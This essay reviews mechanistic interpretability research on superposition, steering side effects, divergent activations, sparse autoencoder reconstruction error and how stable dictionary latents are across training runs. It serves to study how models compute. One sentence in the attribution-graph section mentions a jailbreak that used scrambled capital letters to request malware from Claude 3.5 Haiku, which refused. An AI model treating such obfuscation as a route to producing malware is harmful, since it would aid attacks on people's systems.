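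The effect of one feature on another's reading is called interference, and its size is the overlap dᵢ·dⱼ, here −0.5. A network can remove some interference by replacing negative readings with zero. The readings in the second row then become exactly right, and those in the third row show the right features at half strength, but this doesn't help with the last row. Positive overlap is harder to remove because it makes an absent feature look present. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) counts only positive overlap as harmful.

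### Setting a few features at a time

The usual defence is that a text expresses only a few of the features a network can represent, so combinations like the last row hardly ever occur. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, make this exact. With the directions themselves as probes, the reading of feature i is

$$\hat z_i = z_i + \sum_{j \neq i} z_j\,(d_i \cdot d_j)$$

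If at most k features are active, none has a value above 1, and every overlap is smaller than ε/k, the total interference is less than ε. For example, with ten active features, keeping all overlaps below 0.01 keeps every reading within 0.1 of its value.

Garg and colleagues prove that, for a fixed tolerance, a number of dimensions proportional to k² log M is enough for M features with k active, and that a layer needs nearly that many. Because M appears only inside the logarithm, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, but doubling k requires roughly four times as many dimensions. Non-linear methods of reading the features need only about k log(M/k) dimensions. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) relies on the same mathematics for its claim that sparse values can be recovered from a well-behaved dictionary.

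In a layer with 4,000 coordinates, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√4000, or 0.016. If ten other features are active at strength 1 and their overlaps with a given feature have random signs, their total interference with it is usually about 0.05. With a thousand active features, the total would be about 0.5, as large as the effect of one feature on another in the triangle.

The defence replaces independent fixability with the weaker requirement that combinations with at most k active features be available, with each reading close to its chosen value. This still allows most of the experiments researchers want to do, such as changing one feature while holding a few others almost fixed. With 1,000 on–off features and at most ten active at once, about 10²³ combinations remain.

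The full requirement, however, covers about 10³⁰¹ combinations. The limit also creates a new dependence between the features, because if ten are already active, a researcher has to turn one off before she can turn on another. And "almost fixed" can hide a large total change. The entries on the diagonal of DᵀD add up to M, and the matrix has at most n non-zero eigenvalues, so its squared entries add up to at least M²/n. Raising one feature by 1 therefore changes all the readings by amounts whose squares add up, on average, to at least

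$$\frac{M}{n}$$

The squared changes in all the readings sum to 1.5 for the triangle and 64 for the GPT-2 dictionary, and the intended change contributes only 1. If the other 63 in the dictionary were spread evenly, each of the other readings would change by about 0.036. Many small changes do no harm if each has no effect on later layers, as activation plateaus suggest may be the case, but they could matter if a later layer adds them up.

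### Which features overlap

The probe vector used to read a feature can differ from that feature's direction. Garg and colleagues show that two features with strongly overlapping directions can still be read perfectly, provided each probe is perpendicular to the other feature's direction. Interference therefore depends on the overlap between one feature's probe and another feature's direction. Because the rank limit still applies, separate probes can redistribute the interference but cannot remove all of it when M exceeds n.

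Early evidence about which features interfere with each other came from very small networks. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it, replacing negative results with zero. With five features of unequal importance in two dimensions, the outcome depended on how often the features were active. When all five were always active, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was inactive 80% of the time, it stored four features as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Networks that didn't replace negative results with zero never stored more features than they had dimensions.

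An opposite pair is an even smaller example of the rank problem, because turning on both features gives the same activation as turning on neither. The networks tended to use this arrangement for features that never occurred together, where it doesn't increase the training loss. Features that occurred together tended to get perpendicular directions. In one experiment, a network with ten dimensions stored two groups of ten features. The features in each group always occurred together, and their directions were nearly perpendicular.

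This supports the defence for ordinary inputs. If only one of the groups is active, a researcher can set its ten features almost independently. But its ten perpendicular directions fill the space, so the other group's directions must overlap with them. Interference is therefore likely to be worst for unusual combinations of features, which researchers often need to separate the effects of two features. Elhage and colleagues thought the neat shapes might be partly specific to their toy networks, and expected real networks to be less regular.

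### Side effects of steering

In a language model, interference should appear as side effects of steering with a single feature. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes perpendicular feature directions as ideal, because changing one feature then leaves the others unchanged, and adds that nearly perpendicular directions are often enough for steering. Perpendicular directions guarantee unchanged readings of the other features only at the edited layer, because later layers are non-linear and can still combine the features.

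Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, measured the side effects of steering 300 latents in each of four models. Duan added each latent's dictionary direction to the activation at the last token of many texts, then counted how many latents in a later layer changed by more than 0.05. In GPT-2 Small, latents whose directions were close to many others tended to change more of the later latents (rank correlation 0.47).

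Interference would produce such a correlation, but results varied across the other models. Counts predicted from the dictionary's geometry alone had rank correlations with the measured counts of 0.51 in GPT-2 Small, 0.54 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.33 in Gemma-2-2B and only 0.09 in Pythia-70M. In Llama, the best single predictor was how strongly the latent's direction directly affected the output scores, rather than how crowded the directions around it were.

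Duan also used the predictions to choose latents that should have few side effects, and tested them on new texts. They had fewer side effects than latents he expected to do badly, but still had some. In Llama, the chosen latents disturbed 0.21 later latents per unit of change in the output scores, compared with 0.28 for the others. In GPT-2 Small, the figures were 3.5 and 4.0.

The count doesn't distinguish interference from ordinary causation. If adding a "dog" direction activates a later latent for "pet", the researcher may have changed exactly what she intended. The inconsistent effects of the same edit on the output are a more direct sign of trouble. Duan compared each text's change in output scores with the average change for that latent, using absolute cosine similarity, which would be 1 if every text changed along the same line. It was about 0.6 for the better latents in GPT-2 Small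 but only about 0.2 in Llama. So knowing which latent someone added, and by how much, doesn't help much in predicting how Llama's output will change for a particular text.

### Features on curves

Some features need more than one coordinate, and those coordinates are not free to vary separately. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports circular representations of weekdays and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. It also reports that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to answer questions that involve adding days or months. If a circle has radius 1, its coordinates satisfy

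$$c^2 + s^2 = 1$$

If only points on the unit circle count as possible states, the coordinates c and s fail independent fixability as separate variables. For example, setting c to 1 forces s to be 0. The angle is a better variable because it takes one value at a time and determines both coordinates.

A straight line between the representations of two days misses the days in between. If the seven days are equally spaced around a circle, Monday and Thursday are 154 degrees apart, so the point halfway between them is only 0.22 of the radius from the centre and represents neither Tuesday nor Wednesday clearly. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares the straight path with the curve through the days on questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" Steering along the curve changed the model's answers in an orderly way,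 while steering in a straight line produced output distributions far from those of normal runs.

Steering activations along a straight line can also change a property that the researcher wanted to keep fixed. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), a model predicts numbers that follow a normal distribution, and the activations for different means lie on a curve. Steering along a straight line from a mean of 300 towards 700 was meant to change only the mean, but the distribution had become too wide by the time its mean reached 500.

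The circle may not be the right description of weekdays either. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) re-examines it in Llama-3.1-8B, partly with 6,720 prompts that divide confidence between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." If a model represents divided confidence as a point inside the circle, two variables are needed, the angle and the distance from the centre.

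### Activations that no input produces

Setting features independently often creates activations that the network never produces by itself. Grant and colleagues, in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call these divergent representations. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius r. If a researcher takes the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r), she gets (r, r), which lies outside the disc at a distance of r√2 from the centre. They prove that such swaps always stay inside the natural set only if that set has the form

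$$I_1 \times I_2 \times \dots \times I_n$$

where Iᵢ contains the values that coordinate i naturally takes. This is independent fixability applied to the natural activations. If these also form a convex set, it must be a box with sides parallel to the axes.

Grant and colleagues found that three common methods of editing activations in Llama-based models each produced activations further from the natural ones than two natural samples were from each other. The methods were adding the average difference between two conditions, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and swapping subspaces found by distributed alignment search.

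Divergence alone doesn't invalidate an experiment. Interventions are supposed to break normal correlations, and a voltage clamp also puts a nerve cell into states that a normal impulse never produces. The experiment's validity depends on whether the mechanism under study still works the same way. Grant and colleagues therefore distinguish harmless from "pernicious" divergence.

Divergence is harmless to many claims if later computation ignores it. The simplest case is a change v that the next weight matrix W removes:

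$$W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh$$

If only the sign of a feature affects the output, giving the feature an unnatural magnitude doesn't change the output as long as the sign is right. But it can still matter for a claim about the intermediate steps, because two activations may lead to the same output while producing different values in an intermediate layer.

Pernicious divergence can activate a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive for natural activations of the relevant kind. In one example, a small network answers "A" if any of three hidden units is active. Natural A activations turn on the first or second unit, but never the third. Adding the average difference between A and B activations to one of the B activations changes the answer to "A", but does so by turning on only the third unit. The result seems to confirm a researcher's hypothesis, but it doesn't show how the network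 normally reaches that answer.

The edit can also have a dormant effect, which appears only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extended the network so that it could output "C", depending on another number supplied by the context. The edited activation still gives "A" when that number is 0, but gives "C" when it is 0.8, although no natural activation in the example does. A researcher who tested only 0 would miss this. Whether a divergence is harmful therefore depends on the claim being made, and Grant and colleagues have no general method for deciding.

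Distributed alignment search can reduce the divergence between edited and natural activations by penalising the distance between an edited activation and the average of natural activations with the intended values. In a simulated task with ten classes, training on this penalty alone instead of on behaviour reduced the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, measured by how far the edited points would have to move to match the natural ones. Swaps had the intended effect more than 99% of the time with either method. Across 30 training runs, lower divergence was associated with better accuracy on classes outside the training set. A hidden pathway could still be active even when divergence is lower.

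*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves more generally that a steered activation almost surely differs from every activation a prompt can produce. The proof assumes, among other things, that rounding has no effect. There are only countably many prompts, so their activations are separate points in a continuous space, and adding a steering vector has essentially no chance of landing on one. Even if someone chooses the vector to match another prompt exactly at one token, the activations almost surely differ at the next.

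An exact match is a very strict standard, though. An activation could differ slightly from every natural one and still have the same effect. Mishra and colleagues leave near-matches to future work, but in three models with about a billion parameters or fewer, they searched for the tokens whose natural activations came closest to the steered ones. Even the closest natural activations were far from the steered ones, and the tokens that produced them usually spelled out the original prompt, so steering had moved the activations away from that prompt without bringing them close to another.

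One response is to correct the activation after editing it. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) describes a model trained on real activations, which can help keep steered activations close to the real distribution. This may keep hidden pathways inactive, but it also makes it harder to set features independently. If two features nearly always occur together, an activation with only one of them is unusual, and the correction may put the other back. In Grant and colleagues' example, moving the edited activation back among the natural A activations removes the change of answer. They take this as evidence that the original effect came from divergence. In a large network, however, a researcher may not know whether the correction has removed an artefact or undone the intervention.

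## Reconstruction error as an omitted cause

Researchers who use a sparse autoencoder usually interpret only the sum of its active latents and set aside the error, the part of the activation that the sum leaves out. But the network's later layers take the whole activation as input, so the error affects them too. The error is often small. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) reports that it accounted for 1–15% of the variance in the activations of Pythia-70M. But even a small error can have a large effect if later layers respond strongly to it.

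If the error at layer 5 directly affects two latents at layer 6, a graph of only latents omits a cause they share, so it isn't causally sufficient. Spirtes uses a double-headed arrow to mark the association that an omitted common cause produces. The graph would need such an arrow between any two later latents that the error affects.

The error and the latents of the same layer are functions of the same activation, so the error does not cause those latents. They can still be correlated, because earlier layers determine both. A latent may then predict a variable in a later layer partly because the error causes that variable.

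### Two answers about one latent

Let f be the value of a latent, e the size of the error along some direction, and y a quantity in a later layer, with

$$y = 2f + 3e$$

Suppose that in ordinary text each extra unit of f goes with half a unit of e on average. A researcher who records only f and y, and fits a straight line, will get a slope of

$$2 + 3\,\frac{\mathrm{cov}(f, e)}{\mathrm{var}(f)} = 2 + 3 \times 0.5 = 3.5$$

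The extra 1.5 is omitted-variable bias, and collecting more text does not remove it. The bias can also reverse the sign of the slope. If the coefficient of e were −6, the slope would be −1, although raising f would still increase y.

If she instead adds one unit of the latent's direction to the activation and leaves the error unchanged, y rises by 2. The slope of 3.5 predicts y from f in similar texts, but not the effect of this edit. Neither number necessarily applies if she rewrites the prompt, because that changes both f and e, by amounts that depend on the new wording.

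An experiment can also give the wrong answer if it drops the error. At f = 1 and e = 0.5, y is 3.5. Suppose the researcher replaces the activation with a reconstruction in which f = 2. The error is now 0, so y is 4. Raising f by 1 appears to add only 0.5 to y, because deleting the error also subtracted 1.5.

### Why latents and errors go together

The size of the bias depends on how strongly the latents correlate with the error. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) measured how well a linear function of the activation predicts the error in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. The linear function predicted 15–72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the dictionary, and 70–95% of the variance in its squared length.

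Engels and colleagues call the part that this function misses the nonlinear error. In one dictionary for Gemma 2 9B, the reconstruction predicted half of this error's variance. They warn that this result may be misleading, because the error is defined by subtracting the reconstruction. That is a good reason not to draw conclusions about where the error comes from, but it doesn't reduce omitted-variable bias, because a correlation that comes from a definition distorts a regression as much as any other.

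One source of correlation is shrinkage, in which a penalty on the sum of the latent values makes them too small. If a latent has the value 0.8 when the activation contains 1 unit of its direction, the error contains the other 0.2, so the latent and the error rise and fall together. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports that, in a toy setting, refining the latent values of such a dictionary raised them by 22.5% and closed 91.2% of its reconstruction gap. Refinement barely changed the values in a dictionary that kept a fixed number of latents instead of using the penalty.

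Sometimes a latent matches a feature's direction but doesn't activate at all when the feature is present, so the feature must be in other latents or in the error. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* found this in 14% of the matches it tested in a published GPT-2 Small dictionary.

Shrinkage explains only part of the predictable error in newer dictionaries. Engels and colleagues found a cosine similarity of about 0.5 between the predicted error and the activation. If shrinkage were the whole explanation, the two would point in nearly the same direction, and the similarity would be close to 1.

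*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) suggests another source, using an idealised model of sparse coding. Suppose that passages of reasoning share a few typical words but differ in many other ways. One latent can capture the words with little penalty, while the remaining variation needs many small values, each of which adds to the penalty. Training therefore tends to keep the words and leave out much of the rest. A regression would then attribute to the latent for those words effects of the reasoning that the dictionary missed.

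### Whether the network uses the error

Reconstruction error would be harmless if it had no effect on later layers. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, tested this by replacing activations with their reconstructions and comparing the effect with that of random changes of the same size. The reconstructions changed the model's next-token probabilities about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random changes did, and shrinkage did not explain the gap.

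The comparison depends on how the random change is chosen, because the network may hardly respond to a direction chosen at random. Engels and colleagues report that in two follow-up studies the gap disappeared when the random change pointed along the difference between two real activations. This weakens the claim that the errors are unusually damaging, but it still suggests that they are about as damaging as ordinary variation of the same size, which the network uses.

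Engels and colleagues also added the linear and nonlinear parts of the error back to the reconstruction separately. Each part reduced the damage to the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size, so both affect later layers. A new autoencoder left 59% of the variance unexplained when trained on the nonlinear part, compared with 54% for the linear part, and the latents it learned from the nonlinear part were somewhat harder to interpret. This suggests that the nonlinear part contains fewer features that a better dictionary could learn.

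The published version of *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* postulates another kind of error, "introduced error", which comes from the autoencoder itself. Such an error could make an ablation misleading. Suppose an activation contains nothing along a direction g, but the reconstruction mistakenly includes 0.3g. The error then contains −0.3g, which cancels it. If a researcher deletes the error, later layers receive 0.3g that was never in the activation. The output may change a lot even though the dictionary has missed no feature.

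### Error nodes in circuits

Marks and colleagues deal with the omission by making the error a node in the causal graph, alongside the latents. They studied how Pythia-70M chooses between singular and plural verbs, and scored each circuit C by its faithfulness:

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here m measures the model's preference for the right verb, M is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every node set to its average. For m(C), only the nodes outside the circuit C are set to their averages. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. The neuron circuits had no error nodes, because using the neurons themselves leaves no reconstruction error.

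The comparison favours the latents partly because an error node is a whole vector and can do much more than one neuron. Removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupted the model, while removing those in the attention and MLP blocks did less harm.

*What is the functional role of SAE errors*, an exploratory study of Gemma-2 2B, traced how the errors affect later layers. The task used sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next verb must agree with "girls". Replacing the residual-stream errors at the last word with their averages, in all but the last two layers, reduced faithfulness to 0.13. Restoring about 25 latents in layers 18 and 19 to their normal values raised it to between 0.75 and 0.85. Much of the errors' effect therefore seems to run through a small group of later latents, as we would expect if the errors help cause those latents to activate.

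The study proposes that the errors contain intermediate steps of features that the network builds over several layers. They could also contain complete features that the dictionaries missed. A reader suggested a third explanation, that later blocks handle the reconstructions badly because, without the errors, they are unusual inputs. But copying errors from a sentence with the other kind of subject moved the model towards the other verb form, which is hard to explain if the errors only keep the activation within its normal range.

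### The share of influence that passes through errors

Anthropic's attribution graphs use transcoders, which learn to predict an MLP block's output from its input through sparse latents. In the cross-layer version, a latent can also contribute to the outputs of all later MLP blocks. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced all the MLP blocks of an 18-layer model with their largest cross-layer transcoder. The most probable next token stayed the same for 50% of the test prompts. To study one prompt, they add the part of each block's output that the transcoder misses as an error node, so that the activations and the output match the original model's exactly.

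They measure influence by rescaling the strengths of each node's inputs, ignoring their signs, so that they add up to 1. If A is the matrix of these strengths, the influence along paths of every length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Two scores summarise the result, and *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines both. Completeness is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from latents or input tokens instead of errors, with more weight on influential nodes. Replacement is the share of the influence from the input to the output that passes only through latents. Ameisen and colleagues give these scores for one prompt, with 10 million latents in each case:

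| Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

About 39% of the influence on the output therefore started at error nodes in the first graph, and about 63% in the second. The nodes' direct inputs were almost equally complete in the two graphs, but errors accumulate along a path. If 80% of every node's input is explained, a path of two steps is 64% explained and a path of four steps only 41%. Cross-layer transcoders shorten the paths, in another example from an average of 3.7 steps to 2.3, and this may account for much of their advantage.

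The share varies between prompts. When someone used scrambled capital letters to ask Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace why the model refused. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, both scores rose as conversations got longer, and the reason is still unclear. A large share may also be a sign of faulty reasoning. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) includes the influence of error nodes among the inputs to a classifier that is meant to detect faulty reasoning steps.

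Simplified graphs leave out more than these scores suggest, because researchers prune them to make them readable. In one example, cutting a graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowered its completeness from 0.87 to 0.70, with the pruned nodes counted as errors.

### What an error node restores

Adding the error to the graph completes the account of y only if the graph also shows what determines the error. In attribution graphs, error nodes have outputs but no inputs. Suppose an earlier latent a determines both variables in the worked example, with f = a and e = 0.5a. On a prompt where a = 2, the graph correctly attributes 4 units of y to f and 3 to the error. If we then set a to 0, f and e both fall to 0 in the network, so y is 0, but the error stays at 1 in the graph, so the predicted y is 3.

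The error node in such a graph is therefore a constant recorded from one run. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that a model corrected in this way matches the original only on the given input. It may respond differently even to an edit on that input. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in both models. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the differences grew in later layers. The errors are only part of the reason for these differences, because the corrected model also holds attention patterns fixed, which leaves out another set of causes.

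Circuits like those of Marks and colleagues also have arrows into error nodes. Once a graph includes all these arrows, the error is no longer an omitted cause. But this makes causal sufficiency easy to achieve, even with an empty dictionary. The error would then be the whole activation, and a graph with one error node per layer would include every cause without explaining anything. A useful graph has to be causally sufficient, and most of the influence in it has to pass through variables that someone can interpret.

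Explaining the error with known variables would help, but progress so far is limited. Engels and colleagues tried to predict the error at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B from the reconstructions of earlier parts of the model, and accounted for at most about 10% of it.

### Larger dictionaries and transcoders

A larger dictionary leaves less error. Ameisen and colleagues found that completeness and replacement scores improved as the number of latents grew, with diminishing returns. Their largest transcoders still had a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

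Larger dictionaries may not remove the remaining error. In the middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied, wider dictionaries had less linear error, but the nonlinear error stayed about the same for a given number of active latents. Larger dictionaries also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. A better search for the latent values reduced the unexplained variance by 3–5% and hardly changed the nonlinear error. Claflin, in *Feature Integration Spaces*, proposes that networks also encode how features combine, which a sum of separate features would miss. If so, adding more latents of the same kind would not be enough to remove the error.

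Reducing reconstruction error also doesn't guarantee a better causal model. In Ameisen and colleagues' comparison of edits, larger dictionaries were slightly worse at predicting the direction of the effects and considerably worse at predicting their size. Cross-layer transcoders carry a similar risk because their paths are short. For an analogy about capital cities, a per-layer graph showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" latents reinforcing one another over several layers, while the cross-layer graph did not show this interaction. If the network works the way the per-layer graph shows, the cross-layer graph has less error but the wrong mechanism.

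*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compares six autoencoders at one site in Gemma-3 1B on how well the effects of separate latents predict their joint effect. Across three tasks, the correlation between reconstruction error and mistakes in predicting the sign of the joint effect ranged from −0.11 to −0.01. A measure based on the effects themselves had correlations of 0.27 to 0.43 with the same mistakes. The sample is small, but within it, reconstruction error would have been almost no help to a researcher choosing variables for a causal model.

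## Whether the variables depend on the method that found them

Two researchers can train the same kind of sparse autoencoder on the same network and text and still get different latents, because training starts from random weights. If one claims that a certain latent causes refusals, the other's dictionary may not contain that variable. We can call a variable an artifact if its identity changes with choices that have nothing to do with the network or its data. The clearest example of such a choice is the random seed, which fixes the starting weights. Dictionary size is a less clear case because, although it has no bearing on the network, a researcher can state it as part of the claim.

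One way to look for artifacts is to repeat the training with another seed. If a variable fails to return, its identity depends partly on the seed, though even a variable that returns may come from a bias that all the runs share. Another way is to apply the method to a control network with random weights, as Sutter and colleagues did with alignment maps. If the results there are equally good, the original ones are not evidence of learning. A third check is identifiability, which means that the evidence could, in principle, single out one answer. Without it, more runs and more data of the same kind won't help. Even when identifiability has been proved, the answer still depends on the proof's assumptions.

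### Training the dictionary again

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two dictionaries of 32,768 latents on one MLP block of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order but different random seeds. Latents have no natural order, so they paired each latent in one dictionary with one in the other to make the average similarity as high as possible. A latent counted as shared if pairing by encoder vector and pairing by dictionary direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. The two dictionaries shared 42% of their latents. For dictionaries of 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

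A similarity of 0.7 allows two directions to be 46 degrees apart, so "shared" doesn't mean identical. But 0.7 is still far above chance. In a layer with 768 dimensions, the closest of 32,768 random directions to a given direction would usually have a similarity of only about 0.15.

Across nine dictionaries trained with different random seeds, about 35% of the latents in one dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these had convincing descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well where it would activate, but the latent matched to it in another dictionary had a similarity to it of only about 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of the features the network really uses.

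Later work measured how often each latent returns. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2. They call a latent stable if at least 95% of the other runs contain a match, and unstable if at most 5% do. They also compared several designs. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest latent values, while JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent:

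| Design | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on latent values | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

Instability therefore depends heavily on the design, and longer training reduces it only up to a point. In the main TopK setting, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Removing unstable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even though four times as many unstable latents were removed to allow for their lower activity.

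The number of active latents can matter even more. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three dictionaries on Pythia-70M at each of three settings. With 64 active latents, 64% of the dictionary's latents reappeared in both other runs. With 256, only 3.4% did, although most latents in that dictionary hardly ever activated. Statistics from a single run predicted fairly well which latents would reappear. The best predictor was how close a latent's direction was to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. The researchers had expected crowded directions to be less stable, but they were more stable.

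Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, reporting a consistency of 0.80 for TopK dictionaries on Pythia-160M. This is the average similarity of paired latents, so it isn't comparable with a 42% share of latents above a threshold. The average was 0.96 for the most frequently active latents but 0.51 for the rarest, which gives researchers interested in rare behaviour reason to worry.

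The studies also disagree about which dictionary designs are most consistent. Song and colleagues found TopK among the most consistent, whereas Paulo and Belrose, and Gerasimov and colleagues, found dictionaries with a penalty on latent values more stable than TopK. This may be partly because Song and colleagues' penalised dictionaries had many rarely active latents, which lowered their average consistency.

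Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect agreement. Suppose two dictionaries reconstruct the data exactly with k active latents each, and no two lists of k latent values give the same activation. With enough suitable data, the dictionaries must then be the same apart from the order and scale of their latents. The theorem guarantees this for a set of

$$k \binom{M}{k}^{2}$$

activations, where M is the size of the dictionary. For M = 16,384 and k = 64, that is about 10³⁶³. Fewer may be enough, but the theorem doesn't promise it, and real dictionaries leave a reconstruction error.

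A dictionary that fails to repeat isn't necessarily wrong. In one of Song and colleagues' simulations, each dictionary had 160 latents to represent 80 known features. The dictionaries matched the true features closely (0.95) but matched one another less well (0.77), because they used their spare latents differently.

Getting the same dictionary from a second run does not prove that it is right either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) simulated 3,200 features of very unequal frequency in 100 dimensions. Three of the four designs it tested explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most common. A run with a second seed would probably favour the same common features, and the agreement would give no information about the features that both runs had missed.

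All four of these seed comparisons also used the same text for every run, and at least three kept it in the same order. As Lim and colleagues point out, a shared order probably makes the dictionaries easier to match.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. These were either the weights from before training or random numbers with the same average and spread as the trained weights. A language model then described each sampled latent based on passages that activated it, and used the description to judge which tokens in other passages activated the latent.

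The scores for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in the smallest models. Scores fell to about chance only when Heap and colleagues gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared, so that a word no longer had a consistent representation.

An obvious objection is that some of this structure comes from the text. Suppose the vectors that enter the network are already sums of a few directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and most entries of z are zero. A random matrix W then gives

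$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

This is the same sparse list z with new directions. An autoencoder that recovered z would describe real structure in the text after it has passed through a random network. Heap and colleagues discuss this possibility and another, that random non-linear layers add sparsity. They leave open which is the main cause.

Even if the objection is right about the latents, their scores don't support the usual inference. A latent for the word "Paris" may be genuine in both networks, but a good description of it doesn't show that the network learned anything about Paris in training. Heap and colleagues don't deny that autoencoders find more in trained networks, and one of their measurements suggests that they do. Latents in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every layer, while those in the trained networks responded to a wider variety of tokens in later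 layers.

Repetition also distinguishes trained networks from random ones better than descriptions do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable share fell sharply, although the descriptions could still score highly. This counts against the simplest form of the objection, because if a random network passed on one fixed sparse list and the autoencoders recovered it, different seeds should have agreed.

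Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. In one version, the dictionary directions kept their random starting values throughout training. In another, they could move only until their similarity to those values fell to 0.8. A third fixed the encoder's weights, which largely determine when each latent activates. Across tests on language models, Korznikov and colleagues report an interpretability score of 0.87 for these restricted autoencoders and 0.90 for ordinary ones. On a test of precise edits to the model's knowledge, the restricted autoencoders scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that training found the right directions, because directions close to random ones can support edits about equally well.

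### Whether the evidence could single out one answer

Neither repetition nor a random control can show whether a unique answer exists. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to settle this before interpreting anything. They group hypotheses that no available observation or experiment can distinguish into equivalence classes. The available evidence can identify the class but not which hypothesis in it is correct. Their example is a pair of iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Looking at them or weighing them won't reveal the difference, but a magnet will.

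Causal representation learning is the study of how to recover causal variables from raw data. Researchers assume that hidden variables c produce the observations x through an unknown function g, and look for conditions that determine c up to the order and scale of its entries. Some condition is necessary because the translation problem from the two-particle example arises here too, and is harder because nobody knows either set of variables at the start. The usual remedy is data from several different interventions on the hidden variables.

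Joshi and colleagues describe an autoencoder that learns from pairs of texts between which some concepts change. Suppose an activation contains s·a + t·b, where s is the sentiment, t is the topic, and a and b are their directions. The difference between the activations for two texts is

$$\Delta h = \Delta s\,a + \Delta t\,b$$

If some pairs differ only in sentiment and others only in topic, the differences lie along two lines, from which the method can recover a and b. If sentiment and topic always change by the same amount, every difference lies along a + b. More pairs of that kind will never separate a from b, so the method can guarantee only their mixture, which it would return on every seed.

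The guarantees therefore specify which variables a researcher can recover if the assumptions about her data hold, and what changes she needs to observe. They can't establish that the assumptions hold for a language model's activations. They also don't establish that the recovered variables match human concepts, unless the changes in the data match those concepts.

The problem remains even with full access to a small network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025), which Sutter and colleagues cited, lists competing explanations of small networks. According to later work from Méloux's group, the paper found that several incompatible explanations can meet the usual criteria equally well.

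An invented example shows how two different algorithms can pass every test at the same layer. A network receives three bits and reports whether an odd number of them are 1. One algorithm first works out whether the first two bits differ, then combines that with the third. Another starts with the last two bits. Take a layer that still stores all three bits separately. To test the first algorithm, we describe the layer by "the first two differ", the second bit and the third bit, and replace the first quantity with its value from another input. This flips the first bit whenever the two values differ, and the answer changes as the algorithm predicts. A similar description makes the other algorithm pass every test too. Neither description needs a large lookup table of the kind that unrestricted maps allow. No number of tests of this kind at this layer can decide between the algorithms, but tests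 at a later layer might if it stores only "the first two differ" and the third bit.

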